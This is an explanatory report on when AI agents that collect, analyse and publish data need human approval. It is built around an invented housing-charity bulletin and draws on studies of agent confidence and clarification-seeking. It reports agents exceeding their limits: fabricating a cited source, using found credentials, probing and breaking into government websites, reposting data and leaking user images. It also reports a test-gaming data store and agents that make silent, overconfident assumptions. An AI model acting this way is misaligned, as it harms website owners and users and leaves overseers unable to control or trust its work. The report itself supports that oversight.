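# When AI agents that gather, analyse and publish data need a human in the loop

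## What AI agents do with data, and what a human in the loop is

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code. Developers train the language model on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and without tools it can only produce more text. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), a study of agents that prepare survey data, also defines an agent by the connection between a language model and its tools. With a browser and a code runner, the model can find a spreadsheet on a website, add up a column and post the total on a public page without anyone looking at the number first.

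Human oversight is the problem of deciding whether and when a person should look at an agent's work. The usual advice is to keep a "human in the loop", which strictly means that a step does not take effect until a person has approved or decided it. Data work consists of many steps, and a person can be in the loop for some of them and not for others.

### How an agent differs from a script and from a chatbot

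Organisations automated data work long before agents existed, mostly with scripts. A script is a program whose author has written down every step in advance. Because it does the same thing each time, the author can test it and then largely trust it until the input changes. If the owner of a website moves a column in a spreadsheet, the script either stops with an error or copies the wrong column until someone notices. Machine learning made individual steps more flexible. For Canada's 2021 census, an algorithm coded almost 7 million written answers that the standard look-up system could not process, according to Johnson and Williams in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Official Statistics*. That algorithm still performed only one step in the process.

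*A Survey of Data Agents* (2025), which ranks data systems by their autonomy, places a chatbot that only answers questions at level 1. It returns an answer or a piece of code, but it keeps no record of the work's progress and cannot read the files or databases involved. A person plans the work, runs the code and checks the results. That person is in the loop even if nobody planned it, because nothing happens until they copy the answer somewhere.

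An agent removes the copying because it reads the result of each step itself and uses it to choose the next. *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (2025) describes a small agent built to draw charts from official statistics. It has five tools. One lists the available files, another shows the first rows of a file, a third runs code that the model has written, and a fourth lets the model look at the finished chart and correct it. The fifth sends a person a request for help when the agent meets an error or ambiguity it cannot resolve. The model triggers this last tool itself, so a person hears of a problem only if the model has detected one. At an approval point, by contrast, the agent must stop and wait for a person even if it has detected no problem.

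The flexibility that makes an agent useful on dozens of differently built websites also makes it hard to test beforehand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. They conclude that people have to assess an agent's actions while it runs.

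Statistical offices have so far described more modest uses, in which a language model does one step and people do the rest. The Australian Bureau of Statistics used language models to help update its standard list of occupations, and human experts reviewed the drafts. *Generative AI and official statistics* (Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues, 2024) puts the potential saving at more than 1,600 working hours. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) automates coding, which means turning people's own descriptions of their work into numbers from a standard list. Its in-house tool has halved the processing time for occupations, according to ONS's *Firmer footing* (2026). For industries, a tool built on a Google language model raised accuracy from 71 to 80 per cent, which still leaves about one code in five wrong, according to *Brytyjczycy oddają kluczowe dane w ręce AI. Efekty już widać*,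 an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita that cites the Financial Times.

National statistical offices are at an earlier stage with agents that do more of the work. *From AI Assistants to Governed Statistical Intelligence* (2026), a conference paper, proposes a system of cooperating agents for these offices but does not describe one in routine use. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation found in *Innovation and regulatory evolution* that AI in official statistics was mainly confined to research, testing and administrative support. A small organisation with a public website and no regulator faces fewer obstacles to letting agents do everything from gathering data to publishing it.

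### Gathering, transforming and publishing

We can divide that chain into three parts. Gathering means finding and collecting the data. Transforming covers everything that turns the data into results, including cleaning, merging, calculating and interpreting. Publishing means making the results public.

The *Generic Statistical Business Process Model Version 5.2* (2025), maintained by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), divides the production of a statistic into eight phases: Specify Needs, Design, Build, Collect, Process, Analyse, Disseminate and Evaluate. The committee that governs the European Statistical System added the model to its list of standards in February 2017, according to Insee's *Process Modeling*. Gathering corresponds to Collect, transforming to Process and Analyse, and publishing to Disseminate. A statistical office normally goes through the first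 three phases only when it sets up or changes a product. If an agent repeats a job every month, people use those three phases to choose the sources, write the instructions and decide where the agent must stop.

Two of the model's boundaries matter for oversight. The first is between Collect and Process. Collect includes checks on the format of a file, but any transformation of the data belongs to Process. An agent can easily blur this line. If a web page gives a count as "12 (provisional, excludes two hostels)" and the agent writes 12 in a table, it has gathered a figure and also decided that the caveat does not matter. The second boundary is between Analyse and Disseminate. Approval of the statistical content comes at the end of Analyse, and so does disclosure control, which means checking and altering statistics so that published figures do not reveal facts about identifiable people. Somebody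 should therefore have settled whether the numbers are right and safe to publish before an office starts formatting a web page.

UNECE also allows for a formal sign-off between phases, in which someone certifies that the output of one phase is fit to enter the next. Each organisation decides what form the sign-off takes. The model therefore shows where an approval point could go, but it gives no rule for choosing among the possible places.

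### Three arrangements for oversight

The moment at which the person acts separates three arrangements that people often confuse:

- **Human in the loop:** the person acts before the step takes effect. The agent drafts a bulletin, stops, and posts it only after an analyst has approved it.
- **Human on the loop:** the person acts while the agent works. The agent moves from website to website without waiting, and an analyst who watches its log can halt it.
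- **After-the-fact review:** the person acts once the work has taken effect. The agent posts the bulletin, and the next day an analyst compares all or a sample of its figures with their sources.

When the person is absent or busy, the bulletin comes out late if there is a human in the loop, but on time and unchecked under either of the other arrangements.

Many documents use "human in the loop" for all three, partly because the term comes from several fields that gave the person different jobs. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, where the person prevents harm; to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person supplies feedback that developers use to train the system further. Their own broad definition includes giving feedback, validating output, making decisions and labelling data. Under that definition,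 someone who labels last month's mistakes for the next round of training is in the loop, even though they cannot stop this month's bulletin. When an organisation reports that it keeps a human in the loop, readers therefore need to know at which step the person is involved and whether that step can go ahead without them.

### A separate answer for each step

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long treated automation as a matter of degree. An influential scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts alone and ignores the person. Levels 5 to 7 closely match the arrangements above. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before acting, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person.

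A single scale has a weakness, which is that it gives one number to a whole system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages that designers can automate separately:

1. acquiring information;
2. analysing it;
3. deciding what to do;
4. carrying out the action.

Each stage can have its own degree of automation. A system might collect data with no human involvement, analyse them with almost none, only suggest a decision, and leave the action to a person. The same agent may therefore need different amounts of oversight for different tasks, such as reading a file and posting a number.

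Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. An analyst who copied figures from council websites learned which councils revise their numbers and which publish late. Once an agent does the copying, the analyst's job is to check the figures without that knowledge.

### The council example

An invented case makes these distinctions easier to follow. No real organisation, council or figure stands behind it.

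A small housing charity publishes a short monthly bulletin on homelessness in a region with 40 councils. Each council publishes five counts: households that asked for help, households it accepted as homeless, households in temporary accommodation, children in temporary accommodation, and people sleeping rough. Some councils put the counts on a web page, some in a spreadsheet, and some in a PDF report. An analyst used to copy all 200 figures by hand each month. Now an agent collects and merges them, adds up the regional totals and posts the bulletin. The headline figure is the number of households in temporary accommodation.

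| Step | What the agent does | Part of the work | Phase in the UNECE model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds each council's page or file for the month | Gathering | Collect |
| 2 | Opens or downloads it and saves a copy | Gathering | Collect |
| 3 | Reads the five counts and enters them in a table | Gathering, shading into transforming | Collect and Process |
| 4 | Looks for gaps, duplicates and unlikely values | Transforming | Process |
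| 5 | Decides what to do about a missing or doubtful count | Transforming | Process |
| 6 | Merges the 40 records and calculates the regional totals | Transforming | Process |
| 7 | Compares the totals with earlier months and checks for counts so small that they could identify someone | Transforming | Analyse |
| 8 | Writes the text of the bulletin and draws a chart | Transforming, then publishing | Analyse and Disseminate |
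| 9 | Posts the bulletin on the charity's website | Publishing | Disseminate |
| 10 | Corrects or withdraws the bulletin if an error comes to light | Publishing | Disseminate |

The four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues appear throughout the table. Downloading a file is acquisition, comparing a count with last month's is analysis, choosing to carry an old figure forward is a decision, and posting is an action. The charity could let the agent download and compare freely, have it propose what to do about each missing count, and require a person's approval before anything goes online. It could also let the agent post and have a person check afterwards. Step 10 is in the list because the work continues after publication, and UNECE counts retracting a faulty product as part of its Disseminate phase.

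### Why the question is open

If the charity checks every figure, and an analyst needs two minutes to open a source and compare one figure with the table, 200 figures take six hours and 40 minutes. Copying them by hand probably took about as long, so the agent has saved very little time. The analyst may also check later figures less carefully, since people tend to pay less attention as they approve one item after another.

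Now suppose the analyst reads only the finished bulletin. Last month's regional total was 9,100 households in temporary accommodation, and this month's true total is 9,000. One council has 310 of these households, with 620 children in them, but the agent reads the wrong line of the council's PDF and enters 620 as the number of households. The bulletin therefore gives a total of 9,310 and reports a rise, when the number actually fell. The arithmetic is correct, the sentence is well written, and a change of about 2 per cent looks ordinary, so nothing in the bulletin would prompt even a careful reader to check step 3.

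Mitchell and colleagues describe both parts of this difficulty in general terms. They argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch an agent's errors, and that the intermediate steps arrive faster than people can meaningfully review them. Their position paper relies on earlier research, some of it about programmers and chatbot users, and gives no error rates for work like the charity's, but both problems apply to that work too.

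Statistical offices hope to direct human effort to the likely errors. Hoffren (2026) writes in *Pohjoismaat kärjessä tilastotuotannon uudistamisessa*, a Statistics Finland article on modernising Nordic statistics, that automation and AI make this possible. The charity's analyst would then look at perhaps ten doubtful figures instead of 200. How well this works depends on which errors look doubtful. A check for large changes since last month would flag a count that had jumped from 305 to 620, but it would miss a council whose old file the agent had read a second time, because none of its five figures would have changed.

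## How to decide whether a step needs a person

US federal agencies widely use a human in the loop to manage AI risks, but in 2026 some of their technology officials argued that this could not continue everywhere. One was Ankur Saini, chief product and technology officer for several units of the Department of Transportation, including the agency that inspects lorry and bus operators. That agency handles about 500,000 inspections a year and expects that they miss many fraudulent operators. Saini wants agents to request documents from operators and take over other low-risk tasks. He saw no option but to take the person out of high-volume uses like this, because otherwise "your human will always be your limiting factor", according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*.

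Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture (USDA), called a human in the loop "untenable" for a different reason, which was that cuts had left his department without the staff and contractors to do the checking (FedScoop, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted agents to do the work and then report back, which amounts to reviewing it afterwards.

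Other officials disagreed. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said that her department would never remove humans from the process. Tiffany Swygert, who works in IT at the agency that runs Medicare, said the work there was too complex for AI to ever replace humans. But her remark is about jobs, and an agency can keep all its staff and still let an agent act without approval. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection argued that people remain responsible for what they let AI do, just as someone who gives a child a gun has to answer for what happens.

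The two sides are closer than these remarks suggest. Saini would hand over only "benign decisions", and he accepted that government has to be able to explain its decisions. Rojas would require an agent to have "minimal privileges, minimal role". The agency would also need a good framework for managing risk, an analysis of its networks, continuous monitoring of its networks and tools, and a demilitarized zone, which is a buffer network between its internal systems and the internet. These conditions limit the damage an agent can do to computer systems, but they do little to make its work accurate. In the council example, an agent that can only post on the bulletin page can still post a wrong total there.

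Saini's "no option" is also a claim about cost. If each of 500,000 inspections a year needed a two-minute approval, the approvals would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time jobs. Paying for those jobs would be worthwhile if the approvals prevented enough harm. Nobody can judge this for a whole agency at once, because the steps in an inspection or a bulletin carry very different risks.

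### Five tests for a single step

**Can someone undo the step?** At step 6 the agent merges the records of the 40 councils. If it overwrites the only copy of earlier months' data, an analyst who finds a fault cannot undo the merge. The charity can make the step reversible by having the agent write the result to a new file, which the analyst can delete before running the step again. This takes less work than having someone approve every merge.

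**How many people would an error reach?** Up to step 8, an error reaches only the charity's own staff. Step 9 publishes it on the website, where councils, journalists and anyone else can read it. The charity can take the page down but cannot remove the number from an article that has already quoted it.

**Would an error show by itself?** If the agent fails to open a council's PDF at step 3, it leaves a gap in the table that anyone can see. But if it reads the number of children as the number of households, the table is complete and looks normal. Someone has to look for this kind of error or write a test for it.

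**Does the step need a judgement that competent people would make differently?** Suppose one council has published nothing this month. At step 5 the agent could carry last month's counts forward, estimate new ones, or leave the council out and add a note. A statistician could defend any of these, and the choice changes the regional total.

Language models tend to make such choices silently. *ConDABench* (2025), which tests models on data analysis, gives the example question "What is the growth rate?" A human analyst would probably ask which growth rate and over what period, whereas a model tends to choose an interpretation and answer. *ClarEval* (2026), a similar test for coding agents, describes models that take "clean up" to mean deleting every row with a missing value. In the council example, that would drop whole councils from the regional total. The charity's analysts can agree on a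 rule once and have the agent apply it each month, so that a person decides only the cases the rule does not cover.

**Does the step use authority that nobody gave the agent?** The charity gave the agent a login to post each month's bulletin, but the same login also lets it edit old ones. If a council revises its count for March, the agent could rewrite the March bulletin at step 10, although nobody has authorised it to change bulletins the charity has already published.

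*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stay within such limits when nobody states them. It ran 48 computer tasks with five language models, each in four harnesses, which are the programs that pass a model its instructions and run its tools. With full instructions, agents stayed within the limits in 98.7 per cent of runs. When the researchers left the limits out of the instructions but still scored the agents against them, the figure fell to 4.7 per cent, although the agents finished the work about as often as before. The charity therefore cannot count on an agent to infer a limit that nobody has written down. The result is not evidence of disobedience, because nobody had told the agents the rules and the test environment contained forbidden tools on purpose.

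A step that exceeds the agent's authority needs a person even if it is harmless and easy to reverse, so the answers to the five tests can't simply be added up into a score. A silent error also matters less at step 3, where an analyst can still correct it, than at step 9, where it becomes public. Finding and downloading the councils' files (steps 1 and 2) usually raises no concern on any test, so the agent can do both alone as long as it stays on the pages the charity has chosen.

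### When an approval is worth its cost

The tests show where a person might be useful, but they do not show whether the benefit justifies the expense. A short calculation gives a first answer. Let *p* be the chance that the work contains a material error, *L* the loss if that error gets through, *d* the reviewer's catch rate, and *c* the cost of the review, including the delay. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the organisation pays *c* and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so its expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The review is the cheaper option when

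*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left-hand side is the loss that the review can be expected to prevent. The values below are invented.

| Review | *p* | *d* | *L* | Expected saving | Cost *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off before the bulletin's release | 5% | 0.6 | £20,000 | £600 | £150 |
| Check of any one figure | 1% | 0.8 | £200 | £1.60 | £2 |
| Check of one figure that a test has flagged | 10% | 0.8 | £200 | £16 | £2 |

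The sign-off saves four times what it costs. If the other values stay the same, it costs more than it saves once the catch rate falls below 15 per cent. The rate could easily fall that low if the analyst reads only the finished bulletin, which doesn't show that the PDF was misread. To earn the £600, the analyst would have to do more, such as comparing the 40 counts behind the headline figure with their sources.

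Checking all 200 figures would cost £400 a month and save only £320. Suppose that automatic tests flag ten figures, each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Checking those ten costs £20 and saves £160. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the 200 figures contain two errors on average, one of them among the flagged ten. The other is among the remaining 190, where each check would cost £2 and save only about 84p, so only the flagged figures are worth checking.

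The calculation uses the average loss, which hides rare large ones. Most wrong counts might require only an apology to one council, which is how the average comes to £200. An error that reverses the headline, as the misread PDF did, could cost far more. If a single loss could close an organisation, the organisation should spend more than the expected cost of that loss to prevent it. For example, the charity would not survive losing £2 million, but a one in 10,000 chance of that loss has an expected cost of only £200.

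Loss of public trust is difficult to include in *L*. Readers whom one bulletin has misled may doubt the next ten, even if those are correct, and the charity has no way to estimate that loss. The charity pays for the review, but other people may suffer the harm, such as a family whose neighbours can identify them from a very small count. A charity that includes only its own losses in *L* will therefore check too little. Some duties, including legal ones, apply regardless of the calculation.

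The formula applies to one review at a time and treats *d* as fixed. But because of approval fatigue, each extra approval point can lower the catch rate at all the others, so ten reviews that each seem worthwhile when calculated separately may not be worthwhile together.

### Three ways to call a person

The simplest way to make an agent stop at the right moment is a fixed list of actions, such as "post a bulletin" or "change a published page", that always wait for approval. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose a design of this kind. The developer writes down in advance which tools and data an agent may use and where it must pause for a person. Separate software enforces these rules, so they do not depend on the agent's own restraint. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype to demonstrate selected parts of the design.

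A fixed list stops good work as well as bad. With the invented values above, 95 of every 100 bulletins would wait for a sign-off they did not need. The list also covers only the actions that somebody thought of. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that sees the need for human approval only after its agent has processed a first four-figure refund.

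Automatic tests on the data are more selective. Besides large changes since last month, the charity could flag any council whose five counts are all unchanged, which would catch an old file the agent had read twice. Another test could flag any council where the number of households in temporary accommodation equals the number of children, which would catch the misread PDF. These tests cost almost nothing to run on all 200 figures every month.

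Tests are still only as good as the list of errors their writers imagined. Krentsel and colleagues argue that passing a test is only a stand-in for what people want. They describe an agent that was asked to speed up a data store. It made the store six times faster and passed every correctness test, but only by regenerating the predictable test values on demand instead of storing them. Nobody had thought to test whether the store kept whatever values its users supplied. The paper argues from examples like this and does not measure how many errors tests miss in practice.

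The third trigger is the agent's stated confidence, a number the model produces when asked how likely its work is to be right. Thomas Squeo of the consultancy Thoughtworks described a typical use to IT Brew. An agent reads a scanned paper bill, reports 80 per cent confidence, and sends the bill to a member of staff because 80 per cent is too low. Nobody has to foresee the error, but the trigger works only if the agent reports lower confidence when it is wrong.

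### How well agents' confidence matches their accuracy

An agent's confidence can fail as a trigger for human review in two ways. It can be consistently too high, so that an agent that reports 80 per cent confidence is right only half the time. It can also fail to separate good work from bad. Researchers usually measure this separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

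*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found both problems. Three models attempted 100 programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. In a variant, the prompt told this second agent to look for bugs before estimating.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, looking for bugs |
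|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In the ordinary review, 72 per cent of the failed solutions received an estimate of at least 70 per cent, so a threshold like Squeo's would have let many of them through. Changing the wording to ask for bugs reduced that share to 45 per cent but roughly doubled the cost of each review. The AUROC scores improved for two of the three models, but with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

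Asking several models for a second opinion did not solve the problem either. Before any work began, the three models predicted whether each task would succeed. They agreed on 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

Results for web research are better, at least at the end of the job. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on five open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The agents answered hard questions by searching the web and gave a confidence figure at every step. The confidence given with the final answer had an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, no measure of uncertainty scored above 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing their approach. On one set of questions, agents did so at least once in 87 per cent of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average, so an early figure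 often described a line of search that the agent later dropped. The researchers recommend waiting for the final answer and restarting the job if confidence is low.

The gap between 0.85 and scores near 0.5 probably has to do with the kind of failure. The web questions have one short answer, so an agent that never found it has good reason to report low confidence, whereas a faulty program can look finished. Both situations occur in the council example. Confidence may well be a useful signal when the agent cannot find a council's file. There is less reason to expect low confidence when it has read the wrong line of the right file, because the answer looks fine.

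The tool an agent uses also affects how far its confidence can be trusted. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's confidence in its wrong answers. On one set of factual questions, average confidence rose from 88 per cent without tools to 95 per cent after the researchers trained the model to search the web. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 97 per cent without tools to 89 per cent after they trained the model to run code. They suggest that web pages supply plausible but noisy evidence, while code gives a definite result that can contradict the model. If this holds more widely, the charity should trust an agent's confidence less at step 3, where it reads web pages, than at step 6, where it adds up columns. However, the comparison used one small model, and even with code the model was far too confident in its mistakes.

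Recalibrating an agent's confidence scores against real results can fix part of the problem. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the scores can help to rank cases but are not probabilities until this is done. If only 60 per cent of the figures that an agent marked "80 per cent sure" were right, the charity can read 80 as 60. Recalibration does not improve the ranking, though. Kaddour and colleagues could remove nearly all of GPT-5.2-Codex's average error this way, but the corrected scores would still hardly separate good solutions from bad ones.

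Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates further. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded an agent for confidence that matched its eventual success in a simulated environment. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This limit is important for a monthly bulletin, because such an agent might learn that one council's PDF is difficult but be unable to tell which month's it had misread.

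For now, it is reasonable to send a person extra figures that the agent has low confidence in, but not to skip a check required by a test or a fixed list just because the agent is confident.

### Whether agents ask when instructions are unclear

An agent can also bring in a person by asking a question. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests when agents do this, using 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary pieces of information removed or made vague. One database task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor racing without saying how short a quick stop is. The agents could ask a simulated colleague who had the missing information.

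When given all the information they needed, four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic solved between 86 and 91 per cent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When some information was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it, they solved between 5 and 39 per cent. The drop is this large partly because the researchers chose tasks that an agent could hardly pass without every missing answer. The share of gaps that the agents asked about is more informative, and it ranged from 14 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex to 61 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Many of the questions they asked were irrelevant.

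Agents asked even less often in other studies. In three of the four harnesses that Huang and colleagues tested, agents asked a question in only about 9 to 11 per cent of the runs with incomplete or ambiguous instructions. In the fourth they asked in 27 per cent, so the software around a model can matter a good deal. Asking also helped least when the instructions left out limits. Huang and colleagues estimated that giving complete instructions to every agent that asked would have raised compliance only from 4.7 to 9.4 per cent.

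Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, made questions vaguer and gave them to three research agents. Depending on the agent and the type of vagueness, the agents asked for clarification in 0 to 18 per cent of runs and showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing in 47 to 97 per cent. Their answers fitted the original questions much less well, but the citations supported the claims about as often as before. One question concerned a drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs. A reviewer who only compared such an answer with its sources would find little wrong with it.

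Sometimes the agents noticed a gap, stated an assumption and carried on. These answers generally lost more quality than answers where the agent noticed nothing, perhaps because agents notice only the more serious gaps. The charity could therefore treat any stated assumption as a reason to stop.

Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, which improved both its questions and its results, so future agents may do better. Until then, people have to supply most of the missing information in advance. Huang and colleagues advise users to state first which actions and data an agent may use. Wen and colleagues found that leaving out a question's scope or exact terms did more damage than leaving out preferences about the answer. For the charity, that means writing down which date the counts refer to, whether "temporary accommodation" includes hostels, and which pages the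 agent may change.

Most gaps in these instructions come to light only once the agent has started work, so asking it beforehand whether anything is unclear is not enough. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of a database task, its questions covered 11 per cent of the gaps, against 61 per cent when it could also explore the database. A trial run on an old month's data, with an analyst reading every choice the agent made, would find more gaps than a question at the start.

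## Gathering data: sources, access and personal information

An agent can download files from the councils' usual pages without supervision. Problems arise when a page has moved, a website blocks the agent, or a file contains more than the five counts. An analyst might then phone the council, whereas an agent may keep trying other routes until one works, as some of OpenAI's agents did on government websites in 2026.

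### Which sources to trust

The charity first chooses the agent's sources by listing 40 web addresses, one for each council's own statistics page. If the agent had to search for the figures every month, it might use a news article that quotes an old count, or another website's copy of a spreadsheet that the council has since revised.

An agent may create the source it cites. In October 2025 OpenAI tested whether one of its models could cite publicly available data. When the model could not find what it needed, it uploaded a file to a temporary file-hosting service and later tried to cite that file in its answer, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. An analyst who followed such a citation could find a real file that supports the answer, so the analyst has to check who published the source as well as whether it matches the answer.

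Agents can spoil sources for other people too. OpenAI uses the term "agent spam" for posts its models leave on other organisations' websites, which may alter the information there. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* gives the example of agents that used public wiki pages as shared message boards. A page that anyone can edit is a poor source for the bulletin, even if it looks relevant.

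Suppose three councils move their statistics to a shared website. The agent can find the new address and propose it, but an analyst should confirm it with one of the councils before adding it to the list. This takes a few minutes, and the agent can then use the address without further approval. For every figure, the agent should also record the address and the time and save a copy of the file, because councils replace old files. The agent may still copy the wrong number, but that error belongs to the cleaning stage.

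### Whether the agent may enter

Most websites have terms of use, which may let anyone read a page but forbid automated collection, or allow copying but forbid republishing. Many British councils publish information under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone reuse and republish it if they name the source. The licence doesn't cover personal data. Countries differ on whether terms bind a visitor who never clicked "I agree", so a person should read the terms. At 15 minutes a website, an analyst could read the terms of all 40 councils in ten hours, and would have to reread them only when they change.

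Many websites also have a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that the owner wants automated programs to leave alone. The file is only a request, so it does not stop a program from opening those pages. It also does not give permission to reuse content from other pages. A simple script can read each council's robots.txt before every run and remove those pages from the agent's list.

A log-in is a real barrier, but a password may open more than the agent is authorised to use, as with the charity's own website login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, makes the same point about valid credentials in general. If a council supplies a password so that an analyst can download one table, the agent should use it only to download that table. If the agent comes across someone else's password on a web page, it should not use it.

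When a council's website refuses the agent access, the agent should report the refusal and move on to the next council. An analyst can then email the first council, which may send the file.

### OpenAI's agents on government websites

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI then began reviewing what its agents had done on the internet during training and evaluation. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations by 25 September. The websites of four government bodies are relevant here, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

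OpenAI has confirmed that its agents took public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and posted it on another website. Their assignment did not include posting it, according to Huo's NPR report, *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*. The SEC said the agents had not accessed any non-public information. OpenAI added that they had not used SEC credentials or changed the agency's data, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a Russian article based on Associated Press reporting.

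OpenAI has also confirmed that agents read Census Bureau data using credentials they had found online. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, relaying the New York Times, calls these login credentials, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, calls them publicly available developer keys. A developer key identifies a program that requests data and usually doesn't open a personal account, so Constantin's description is milder. It also fits OpenAI's statement that it found no improper access to Census accounts. The Commerce Department, which includes the bureau, said the information was public and contained no private data. OpenAI told Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*, that its models visited the Census Bureau and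 SEC websites during training and evaluation.

The evidence about the Education Department comes from Transluce, a research lab that studies the behaviour of AI systems. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) report that on 17 June agents looking up school statistics made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to break into one of the department's websites. The data they requested match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google test of web research, about which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of pupils reported as victims of racial bullying. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". This points to an OpenAI training or evaluation run, but in late September the company said only that it was still investigating. The department found no impact on its website or databases.

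The Australian case is more serious because an agent did get past access restrictions. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that on 18 June OpenAI's technology gained unauthorised access to a website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Metz and colleagues report that OpenAI acknowledged the intrusion and said it happened while the company was evaluating its models. The Insider reports that OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September, 12 weeks later, and that the company found no sign of access to patient records.

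Some coverage makes the American incidents sound just as bad. The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Agents Meddled With U.S. Government Websites* describes a swarm of agents that bypassed security controls and "ripped" data from the sites. Huo, who is more careful, says that the SEC and Census cases were not hacking as such, since the information was public, and that OpenAI had given these agents access to the internet.

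Even so, the data being public did not settle what the agents could do with them. Anyone may read the SEC's public pages, but posting a copy elsewhere is a separate act, and people who find the copy cannot easily tell whether it is complete or up to date. Anyone may read census tables too, but an agency that issues keys can use the keys to see who is requesting data and to limit heavy users. An agent that borrows somebody else's key defeats both purposes. The Education Department's figures were also open to any visitor who used the website in the normal way.

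The published accounts of these cases give no rate, so it is unclear how often agents behave like this. OpenAI says that most of the activity it has reviewed was routine research. Developers also set difficult tasks in training and evaluation, so a finished product with a narrow job may behave better. But the subject matter was ordinary, and the question about school counsellors closely resembles what the charity asks of its agent every month.

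### How hard the agent may load a website

The agents made more than 200,000 requests to the Education Department's website on 17 June, an average of over two a second all day. That load might slow down a small council's website for everyone else. OpenAI treats this as a harm in its own right and notifies an organisation if its models may have made an online service less available.

The charity's agent needs to make few requests. If it makes three per council, a month's run takes 120 requests and, with a five-second pause after each, about ten minutes. At that rate, the charity would need almost 140 years to make 200,000 requests. The program that fetches pages for the agent can enforce the pause and limit the agent to, say, 300 requests a month. An agent that reaches the limit is probably stuck, so an analyst should find out why before raising the limit.

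A ceiling on requests will not catch everything. Cable and colleagues also found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada's search service over two days, apparently from agents looking for records of divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen of the requests appeared to be attempts to find or exploit a security weakness. The researchers do not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. Someone monitoring only the volume would have had little reason to look closer, so the charity also needs to restrict the agent to the listed addresses and to ordinary downloads.

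### What personal data the agent may keep

The bulletin needs only counts, but the files that contain them may also contain personal data. A council's spreadsheet might include a hidden sheet listing the households counted in the totals, because an official forgot to delete it. Since the agent saves a copy of every file at step 2, the charity would hold the names and addresses of homeless families without having decided to. British and EU data-protection law can apply to such records even if the council has put them online.

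A program can search each new file for warning signs, such as a column headed "date of birth" or far more rows than a summary table needs. If it finds one, it can lock the file until an analyst has looked at it. The analyst can tell the council, delete the personal records and keep the table of counts as evidence for the bulletin.

Agents can also leak personal data. OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting websites, according to Constantin. The images came from accounts whose settings let OpenAI train on their data. Before training, the company removes account details and filters out names, contact details and account numbers, but a person in an image could still be recognised by their face. OpenAI said that it could not link the images back to accounts, but it would not say whether they showed real people.

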